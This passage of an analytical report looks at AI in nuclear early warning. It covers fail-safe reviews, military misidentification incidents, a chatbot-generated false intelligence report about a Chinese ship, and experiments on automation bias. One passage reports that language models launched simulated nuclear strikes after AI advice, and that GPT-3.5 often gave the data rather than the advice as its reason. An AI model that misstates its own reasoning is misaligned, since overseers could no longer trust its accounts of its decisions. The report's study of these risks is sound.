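Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI than about traditional arms control. It argues that armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement made now could still apply to the systems they end up using, despite the common criticism that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. Companies have also published some of their standards and testing practices, which governments could cite without revealing secret programmes. The argument about slow adoption is persuasive for NC3, where some equipment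 is decades old. The argument about company standards is weaker for warning software, because a commercial test cannot show how a classifier would perform in a nuclear attack.

The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. It also wants them to give up plans for prompt retaliation. A firebreak could stop a program from passing an alert to a weapon, but it would not help if a person believed a false alert. Giving up prompt retaliation would give that person more time to find the error.

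### Reviews of nuclear safeguards

A government can look for such errors without an agreement with its rivals. In a fail-safe review, independent experts examine nuclear weapons and related systems for ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised act could lead to the use of a weapon. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that every nuclear-armed state should now hold reviews that take AI into account.

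It argues that AI may undermine assumptions behind the earlier reviews. Reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and could be tested adequately, and that human judgement remained central. A neural network can fail in ways its designers did not foresee, and a person who depends on its assessment may exercise little judgement of their own. The people who build advanced AI also generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review could bring the two groups together before the software enters service.

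Reviewers should base their tests on the American false alarms. They could feed false data into one part of the system and record what each command centre sees, how long staff take to notice, and which independent sources they use. In 1979 NORAD tested new software on a machine that gave live warnings, and reviewers could check that engineers never do this. They could also demand a complete log of the software's mistakes.

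Higgins adds that the warning system must still work if the AI fails, and that leaders should always be able to check its conclusions against independent sources. He also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. These could still fail together if they all received the same faulty sensor feed. A review could test for this by corrupting one feed and counting how many algorithms changed their answer.

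The Federation of American Scientists recommends that reviewers compare each proposed use of AI with alternatives that might achieve as much with less risk, such as simpler technology or changes in doctrine or organisation. Sturdier communications, for instance, may be a better way to gain decision time.

Reviews also have limits. They are periodic, while a supplier may update its software every few weeks, so a model might behave differently months after passing. Most findings would be secret, and a rival would have little reason to trust a public summary. A review that covered only systems the Pentagon labels as nuclear could also leave out the Defense Innovation Unit's tool, which is for missile defence, even if nuclear commanders saw its alerts on their screens.

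## Errors with automated advice in conventional military operations

Crews of warships and air-defence batteries sometimes have only a minute or two to decide whether a mark on a screen is an attack. When crews have shot down the wrong aircraft, investigators could compare the computer's records with what the crew believed at the time. Nobody outside Russia can do this for the 1983 alarm. Two incidents during the 2026 war with Iran are less well documented, but both involved newer software and the intelligence reports commanders use to judge what to expect.

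### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system, then the US Navy's most advanced equipment for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles, followed the airliner correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had told the captain.

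| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing through about 12,000 feet | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder signal | Civilian | Military, of a kind linked to Iran's F-14 fighters |

The military signal was probably genuine but came from another aircraft. A crew member seems to have left a device for reading transponders pointed at the airport after the airliner took off, so that it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The mistake about height is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, and an operator had to work this out by comparing successive readings on a small display. Later analysts suggested that a change in the airliner's track number was another cause. The old number now belonged to an American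 aircraft descending far away, so anyone who asked about that number would have received accurate information about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. In that time, someone could have checked the aircraft's altitude again or consulted the nearby frigate USS Sides, whose captain had judged the aircraft harmless. An officer on the Vincennes did warn that it might be a commercial flight. The crew also checked an airline timetable but missed the flight, partly because it had left late. They radioed warnings, but the airliner did not answer.

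Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and preoccupation with the gunfight had probably led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. They had reason to expect one, because intelligence had warned of Iranian action around the 4 July holiday, and a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, whose crew had not defended the ship in time.

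The error on the Vincennes was closer to rejecting correct output than to trusting wrong output, but nobody on board decided that the computer was mistaken. Rogers relied on what people told him the computer showed. Nuclear warning also depends on spoken reports. Telephone calls between command centres can correct a faulty display or spread a misreading of an accurate one.

A similar failure occurred in the Red Sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighters returning to their carrier, hitting one and narrowly missing another. According to the investigation timeline in Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*, the crew fired both missiles within about a minute. That left almost no time to pass on evidence from outside the cruiser, where the first clear warning came from a legal officer elsewhere in the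 naval group. The officer noticed that a contact others were treating as an anti-ship missile had blue tracks, the usual marking for friendly forces.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object by features such as speed, height and direction. Depending on the settings, either a person must approve the launch or the system fires unless somebody stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

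On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew therefore believed it was heading for them. With about one minute to decide, they fired at the aircraft.

The British board of inquiry found that the crew had very little to check the classification against. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and received no valid reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the identification signals. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider airspace. The best check available was to wait, since the board thought the computer would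 probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The board also criticised the software's rules, which covered anti-radiation missiles in general and were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognising false alarms.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how the soldiers had kept their launchers on standby to try to prevent an automatic launch and keep a human in the loop. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but gave no order to fire. This seemed to be a preparatory step, but the computer was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

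In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It pointed out that about sixty batteries had watched an airspace through which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen somewhere. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and wrongly shot down two coalition aircraft. Those two were only about one in 20,000 of the coalition's flights, but they were 18 per cent of the eleven targets in this count. Real missiles were rare, as they are in nuclear warning, so even a low error rate made mistakes a large share of the engagements.

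John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, blamed the crews' uncritical trust in automation, which he traced to their training and to the way the Army had organised their work. The Tornado case partly supports this. The crew had no other information and believed it might die within a minute, so it had little chance to form an independent judgement. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but it would also have been slower to fire at a real missile.

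### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the fullest summary of how the intelligence report came about.

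1. An analyst in the special operations forces queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded, wrongly, that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
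4. American forces made plans to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off.

All public knowledge of the sequence of events comes from sources CNN did not name. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's breakdown of who said what. Four sources described the plan to intercept. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Only one source said that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". The military commands that journalists asked did not comment.

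The available accounts do not identify the officials who caught the error or explain what made them look again. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was really carrying. Accounts also differ on where the analyst worked. Ynet places the analyst at Special Operations Command and says the manifest data came from its Pacific branch in Hawaii, while *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (Torres, 2026) places the analyst in the Pacific branch.

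IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senators asked for inspectors general to investigate both this episode and the Minab strike. It notes that their letter relied on press reports and did not independently establish the failures. The basic story is credible, since four people confirmed the plan to intercept the ship. The claim that it nearly caused a war is much less certain, because boarding the ship might have led to a serious confrontation or only to an apology.

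If the account is right, the analyst trusted the chatbot too much, while the commanders trusted what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, apparently without knowing that a chatbot had supplied its central claim. They could not allow for the errors a chatbot tends to make if they didn't know one was involved. The false missile counts of June 1980 similarly looked official because they went out in the format of a real warning.

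The episode differed from a missile-warning alarm because no sensor had detected a launch and the commanders were deciding whether to board a ship rather than whether to fire nuclear weapons. They also chose the timing. A cargo ship moves slowly, and they could have followed it for days while somebody reread the manifest. That freedom to wait probably mattered more than any formal safeguard. CNN reported that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking AI-generated information, and the check that worked came only after aircraft had reportedly taken off.

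### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Agahi, the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi treats it as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The evidence for the point about verification is stronger than the evidence that AI selected the school.

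The best-established cause is an out-of-date database. The New York Times (2026), citing the preliminary investigation, reported that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had set the target coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. According to Just Security, a current image would have shown a fence between the school and the base, public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.

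The connection with AI comes mainly from an unreleased internal Pentagon review and concerns the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the review listed over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. The headline therefore goes further than the findings. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, the over-reliance consisted of some Central Command staff expecting Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was responsible neither for the underlying data nor for finding flaws in it.

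An American analyst had noticed the changes to the building in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, calls the missed note and the unconnected systems the two central failures. Better software could have helped by finding the note and comparing it with the target list.

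In another account, the software did give a warning. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relates that three people told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". This seems to conflict with the account of staff waiting for a flag that never came, although the two may concern different programs or people. If staff took the lack of a flag from Maven as a sign that the data were current, the error was automation bias. If officials dismissed accurate alerts to save time, the problem was closer to that on the Vincennes, and more trust in the software might have saved the school. Unnamed former officials and others familiar with the campaign had already blamed people, not AI, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran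 school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

Members of Congress demanded in July that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Until the government publishes them, nobody outside it can tell which of these accounts is right.

The pace of the campaign may have discouraged checking. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That is about one every 86 seconds, although many people shared the work and planners had probably chosen some of the targets long before. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. Commanders, not an incoming missile, set that pace, so the case gives some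 support to the worry that faster software leads people to expect faster decisions, at least in targeting.

### How far the cases apply to nuclear warning

As in a nuclear alarm, the people involved in the shootdowns were under time pressure, expected an attack, and had displays that gave a conclusion but did not make the reasons easy to see. The two situations differ in how much people could check.

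| Case | Time to decide | Independent evidence | Did people use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Another ship's assessment | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Almost none, except by waiting | No |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Not public, but no incoming missile | The underlying intelligence | Yes, at the last moment |
| Minab, 2026 | Not public, but no incoming missile | Current images and the 2019 note | No |
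| American nuclear warning | Perhaps 10 minutes | Radar, and sensor data at other centres | Yes, in 1979 and 1980 |

One poorly connected battery shot down the Tornado, whereas nuclear warning involves several command centres with their own sensor data. That advantage would disappear if the centres all relied on one fused assessment. And in the first half of a missile's flight, before radar can confirm anything, a president may have little more independent evidence than the battery had.

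The sensible choice also depends on the stakes. A Patriot crew risks its own lives by waiting and the lives of two airmen by firing wrongly, so firing quickly can be a reasonable rule even if it sometimes leads to terrible mistakes. A president with submarines that would survive an attack has far more reason to wait. Training and procedures reflect this difference, and the record of crews who fired cannot simply be applied to officers who know that a mistake could start a nuclear war.

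These cases also don't show how often people make such mistakes, and measuring that takes experiments. Investigators study disasters, while the many occasions when a crew was right to overrule or trust a computer leave few records.

The cases of the Chinese ship and Minab are most directly relevant to strategic warning, which also depends on intelligence that few of its readers check. If analysts using a chatbot wrongly reported that an enemy was loading warheads onto its missiles, leaders would think an attack more likely and would be readier to believe the next false alarm, even if the satellites and radars used no AI. Warning staff would also have much less time to trace the false report than the officials who stopped the boarding had.

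## Experiments on whether people override a machine

Experimenters can measure how often people accept a machine's errors by giving hundreds of people the same wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Automation bias takes two forms, acting on a wrong alert and failing to act when no alert comes, and psychologists count them separately.

### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999, when airlines were installing many computers in cockpits to reduce human error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the results should cause alarm about cockpit design. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

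Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge reached its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced these events and displayed what to do. The experimenters told this group that the monitor sometimes failed, while the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

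| Average per student | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the monitor did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the monitor followed all six wrong instructions. The full group with the monitor still did better overall than the students without it, because the monitor was usually right, so a designer who wanted the fewest errors would keep it. That reasoning works for gauges, where one error matters about as much as another, but not for nuclear warning, where a single false alarm could outweigh years of good performance.

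The monitor was right 94 per cent of the time, but the students guessed about 82 per cent on average. They followed its mistakes even though they underestimated its reliability, so too much faith in it does not explain their errors. Students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some were told to check every instruction against the gauges or map. None of this significantly reduced either kind of error. Explaining the two errors in advance helped a little. Students with that training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

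Skitka's result is evidence against relying on a second officer, or a rule requiring verification, to make a warning centre safe. However, the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, and watched the same screen and monitor as the first, so the result does not count against using a second source of data. The American command centres had such a source in 1979 and 1980, when they could compare NORAD's display with data that had not passed through NORAD's computers.

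A further experiment helps explain why people followed the wrong instructions. Seventy students imagined flying an airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was, and they generally chose the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. The distance to the nearest airport made no difference. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges before acting. If they had looked and still preferred the monitor, the same preference should have appeared in the airliner scenario.

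This supports putting each sensor's own report alongside the fused assessment, where warning staff cannot avoid seeing it, because they may not read a report they have to call up. But the students in the airliner scenario had no other tasks, and they had exact reliability figures, which nobody has for a nuclear attack.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this may only show that careful people check more. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Similarly, the crew of the Vincennes reported that an aircraft was descending when the ship's computer had recorded it climbing. An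 officer's sincere statement that a second sensor confirmed the first may therefore be less reliable than a log of what was on the screen.

### A little knowledge of AI

The largest experiment used a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at the aircraft. They gave an answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.

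Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI from their knowledge, familiarity and experience, and found that willingness to change an answer on the AI's advice rose with background and then fell. Their statistical model puts the chance of changing at 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent for people with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this reading, people who have never dealt with AI are wary of it, those who have used it a little trust it too much, and those who know it well have learned where it fails.

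The pattern is plausible, but it is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because the curve counts good and bad changes together and changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was right. The falling part of the curve is also based on few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly, and three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a background index that ran to nearly 0.9.

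The task was also very hard for most people. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has little reason to defend a first answer, so following an apparently well-tested adviser is quite sensible. Another result supports the idea that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changed answers that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

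People changed their answers most often when the adviser was described as a human analyst with extensive testing and training. If the adviser was said to be still in testing, they changed their answers more often for an AI than for a human. People who got every practice round right changed their answers on the AI's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. An officer who is good at reading raw sensor data may therefore be harder to mislead than one who has learned only to operate the software.

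### Cadets and civilians

Few soldiers had taken part in such experiments. For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared only the easier rounds, in which a person could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

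| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two rates for following wrong advice differ because they are based on different sets of trials. The 3.9 per cent is a share of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake. For the adjusted rates, Kahn and colleagues used only the trials with wrong advice, about half of the total, which roughly doubles the figures. They also adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The adjusted rates are a better measure of how often a person accepts a machine's error. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent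 for the cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians, so the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 45 per cent figure for rejecting correct advice, also a share of all trials, is harder to interpret. If the AI was right in half of the trials, people failed to follow about 90 per cent of its correct advice, which is suspiciously high. Kahn and colleagues describe the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals suggest that they counted others too. Each cadet did five easy rounds, and 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so the cadets should have had about 519 easy rounds with advice in total. The count is 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580, and the count is 1,592. If these counts include rounds in which the AI agreed with the first answer, people who answered correctly and kept their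 answer in those rounds would appear to have rejected correct advice.

In that case, the experiment provides very little evidence about algorithm aversion, and it cannot support the conclusion that aversion is much more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues warn that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine. The rates for accepting wrong advice would also be too low, because some people's first answer would already have matched the wrong advice, so they would have had no right answer to give up. The difference between cadets and civilians would probably remain, since the cadets were more often right to begin with.

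The cause of that difference is uncertain. The cadets study military technology and responsible uses of AI, and they changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, whether it was human or AI. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Good training should produce this pattern, but the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52 per cent. The cadets were all at an American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries. The civilian survey dates from 2022, so the cadets had three more years to use chatbots and see them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little for a task based on aircraft shapes. That argument is more convincing for people's ability to recognise the shapes than for their trust in AI.

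Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in this smaller sample, although its effect was the main finding of the earlier study. This makes it harder to attribute the cadets' results to their lessons on AI in particular. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. They also did not test failures to act, because every participant had to answer in every round, with or without a prompt.

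### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

An Israeli study points further towards algorithm aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, using a close replica of AI software for choosing military targets. Its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion. A researcher writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), apparently about the same study, adds that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

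These participants were much closer to real users than Skitka's students. Their reluctance suggests that high stakes can make people more careful, which would be reassuring in a nuclear crisis. But it could also be a mistake, if they rejected good recommendations they would have accepted from a human analyst. Explanations are useful only if they help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. An explanation that made every recommendation more persuasive would reduce aversion but increase automation bias.

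The result is hard to reconcile with press accounts of Israeli officers approving computer-generated targets in Gaza within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Working conditions may explain the rest of the discrepancy. Survey respondents have no superior counting how many targets they approve. An officer who distrusts a machine may still follow it if procedures or workload leave little choice, and an experiment on individual judgement would not detect this.

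Refusing a doubtful strike is also the cautious choice in targeting, because the commander can usually look again later. But a president who dismisses a warning may lose the land-based missiles or be killed. High stakes could therefore make a president more cautious about the machine without making them more willing to wait.

Australian experiments suggest that people may take little notice of the machine at all. Participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on what they saw. *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices Battlefield* argues that both optimists and pessimists about decision-support systems may be wrong to assume that soldiers will give the advice much weight.

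### A false warning of nuclear attack

*AI-nuclear integration*, by Tao Burga, summarises an undergraduate thesis experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's in 1983. They worked through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to study 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also received an assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, but Burga had written the assessments to suit the experiment.

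After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. One group's AI gave good advice all four times. The other group's AI failed once, giving an absurdly high estimate for a low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators again showed little danger, but both groups' AI put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
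|---|---|
| AI had always been right | 31.4% |
| AI had failed once | 9.1% |
| No AI | 8.8% |

This is the most direct evidence that a good record can make a false nuclear warning more dangerous. Participants could see all the data on which the AI had supposedly based its assessment, yet many who had seen it succeed four times gave its conclusion more weight than their own reading of the data. Their estimates of the chance of attack shifted, as did their decisions. Across all the crises, people tended to launch once they put that chance above roughly 61 per cent, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67 per cent would have been just above the threshold.

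The percentages fit small groups of 35, 44 and 34 people, of whom 11, 4 and 3 launched. On those figures, the effect of the reliable AI has a rough 95 per cent range of 5 to 41 percentage points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Burga also had no group that received the same advice from a human expert. A human adviser with four correct forecasts might have persuaded just as many people to launch. The problem would then be excessive deference to any good forecaster, and replacing the machine with a person would not solve it. The AI also gave both a probability and a recommendation, so the experiment cannot show which had more influence. If most of the influence came from the recommendation, a warning system could avoid much of the danger by reporting what it detected without advising how to respond.

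Participants had to choose whether to start a nuclear war based on a forecast, when no missiles were in flight. A president faces a different decision after tactical warning, so the experiment is more relevant to a modern version of RYAN than to a satellite alarm. The 31 per cent figure is also not the probability that a president would launch on a false alarm, and its closeness to the one-in-three average in Barrett and colleagues' model is a coincidence.

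Burga gave the same crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the AI that had always been right, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 gave the warning data as its reason and did not mention the advice. Newer models may behave differently, but the result is another reason to keep a program that checks for false alarms from seeing the conclusion it is checking.

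### Why the results differ

The rates of accepting wrong advice range from 8 to 65 per cent, and differences between the tasks probably explain much of this.

| Experiment | Time to respond | When the advice came | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, simulator | Seconds | Before people had checked | 65% |
| Burga, AI always right before | 105 seconds | Together with the data | 31% launched, against 9% without AI |
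| Kahn and colleagues, civilians | 7 or 10 seconds | After a first answer | 18% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 7 or 10 seconds | After a first answer | 8% |

Whether people form their own judgment before or after they see the machine's advice may matter most. In the aircraft task, people had committed to an answer before the advice arrived, and the screen reminded them of it. In the simulator, people could follow the monitor's instruction without checking for themselves. Nuclear warning is more like the simulator in this respect, because a computer processes the data before anyone sees it, and a president hears the conclusion with no earlier opinion to defend. Warning staff could record their own reading of the sensor data before they see the software's assessment, but this would take time, perhaps more than a president could spare. No experiment has directly compared judging before the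 advice with judging after it.

Time pressure should make people rely more on a machine. In the survey of 9,000 people, respondents did change their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. None of these experiments changed only the time limit, so they cannot show whether two extra minutes would help a president recognise a false alarm. This is a serious gap in the case for using AI to gain decision time. Skitka's students missed events they could easily have seen, which suggests that extra minutes would not help much if they were spent on something else.

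A machine's reliability is useful, but it can also make people less likely to catch its mistakes. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found significantly more errors from automation bias when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Burga's results fit this finding. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a 2026 conference paper by Stein, describes similar evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear settings that experts with a highly accurate system check less for themselves, consider fewer explanations and become less likely to notice when it fails.

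Training can counter some of this, depending on the type. Telling people to verify did little in Skitka's experiments, and telling them about automation bias reduced only one kind of error. Seeing the AI fail once had a much larger effect, returning Burga's participants to the level of people with no AI. Petrov had something like this training by accident, because he knew Oko's faults from working on its algorithms.

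There are two reasons for caution about this remedy. Participants had seen the AI's earlier failure only minutes before the test, and it was the same kind of error, a high estimate for a crisis with little danger. They might not have recognised an unfamiliar error, or remembered the lesson a year later. Distrusting the AI was also the right response in the test crisis. Burga did not report whether people who had seen the failure would still have believed the AI about a real attack that was hard to see in the indicators. A drill that contained only false warnings could teach officers to dismiss real ones too.

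### Crews who have never seen the machine fail

None of these experiments tested people who work in missile warning. The closest are Paul Lushenko's surveys of American officers. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) found that service members were generally sceptical of fighting alongside AI, and that their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint experiment to ask officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. In a conjoint experiment, researchers randomly vary several features of an imagined system to see which ones affect people's answers.

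Such officers may one day advise on nuclear decisions, so their views matter. But Lushenko measured the trust they reported, which can be a poor guide to what people do. Skitka's students, for example, underrated their monitor but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Real stakes could push behaviour in either direction. Burga expects that senior officials might check a warning more carefully than survey participants do, and might be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But stress and a heavy workload make it harder to think independently, and a real system might draw on thousands of indicators, too many for anyone to review, whereas everyone in Burga's experiment could read all 25.

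The largest difference is the length of the machine's record. Skitka's students encountered twelve failures in a single session, and Burga's participants formed their trust after four crises. A warning officer might work with software for years without seeing it make a serious mistake. If a system gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, as in the earlier illustration, an officer who worked 240 shifts in a two-year posting would have about a one in five chance of being on duty for one. If a better classifier removed nine out of ten false alarms, that chance would fall to about 2 per cent, and hardly any officer would have the experience that protected Burga's participants.

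Simulated failures could supply that experience. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with mid-career and senior officers, and with teams, while Burga suggests testing security experts and adding a human adviser. Warning centres could also mix correct and wrong assessments in their own exercises, and record how often crews accept the errors and how often they reject a true warning. They would need to repeat these exercises over years, without telling crews which ones contained a fault. The equipment would need to have no connection to the live displays, to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979.

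## Simulated nuclear crises with people and with language models

The Nuclear Biscuit is a virtual-reality simulation in which each participant takes the oath as president of the United States and soon learns that missiles are on their way. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a disarmament researcher in Hamburg, built it to study decision-making from the alarm to the choice of a response. They ran it with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which supported the project.

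### President for fifteen minutes

*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a virtual-reality simulation in which an alarm sounds and an officer takes the president to a secure room, where a clock counts down from fifteen minutes. The president has to decide before the incoming warheads destroy the American land-based missiles. Fifteen minutes is more than the ten that analysts usually allow, but in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles gives the time to decide as seven minutes, perhaps because the briefing takes up the rest.

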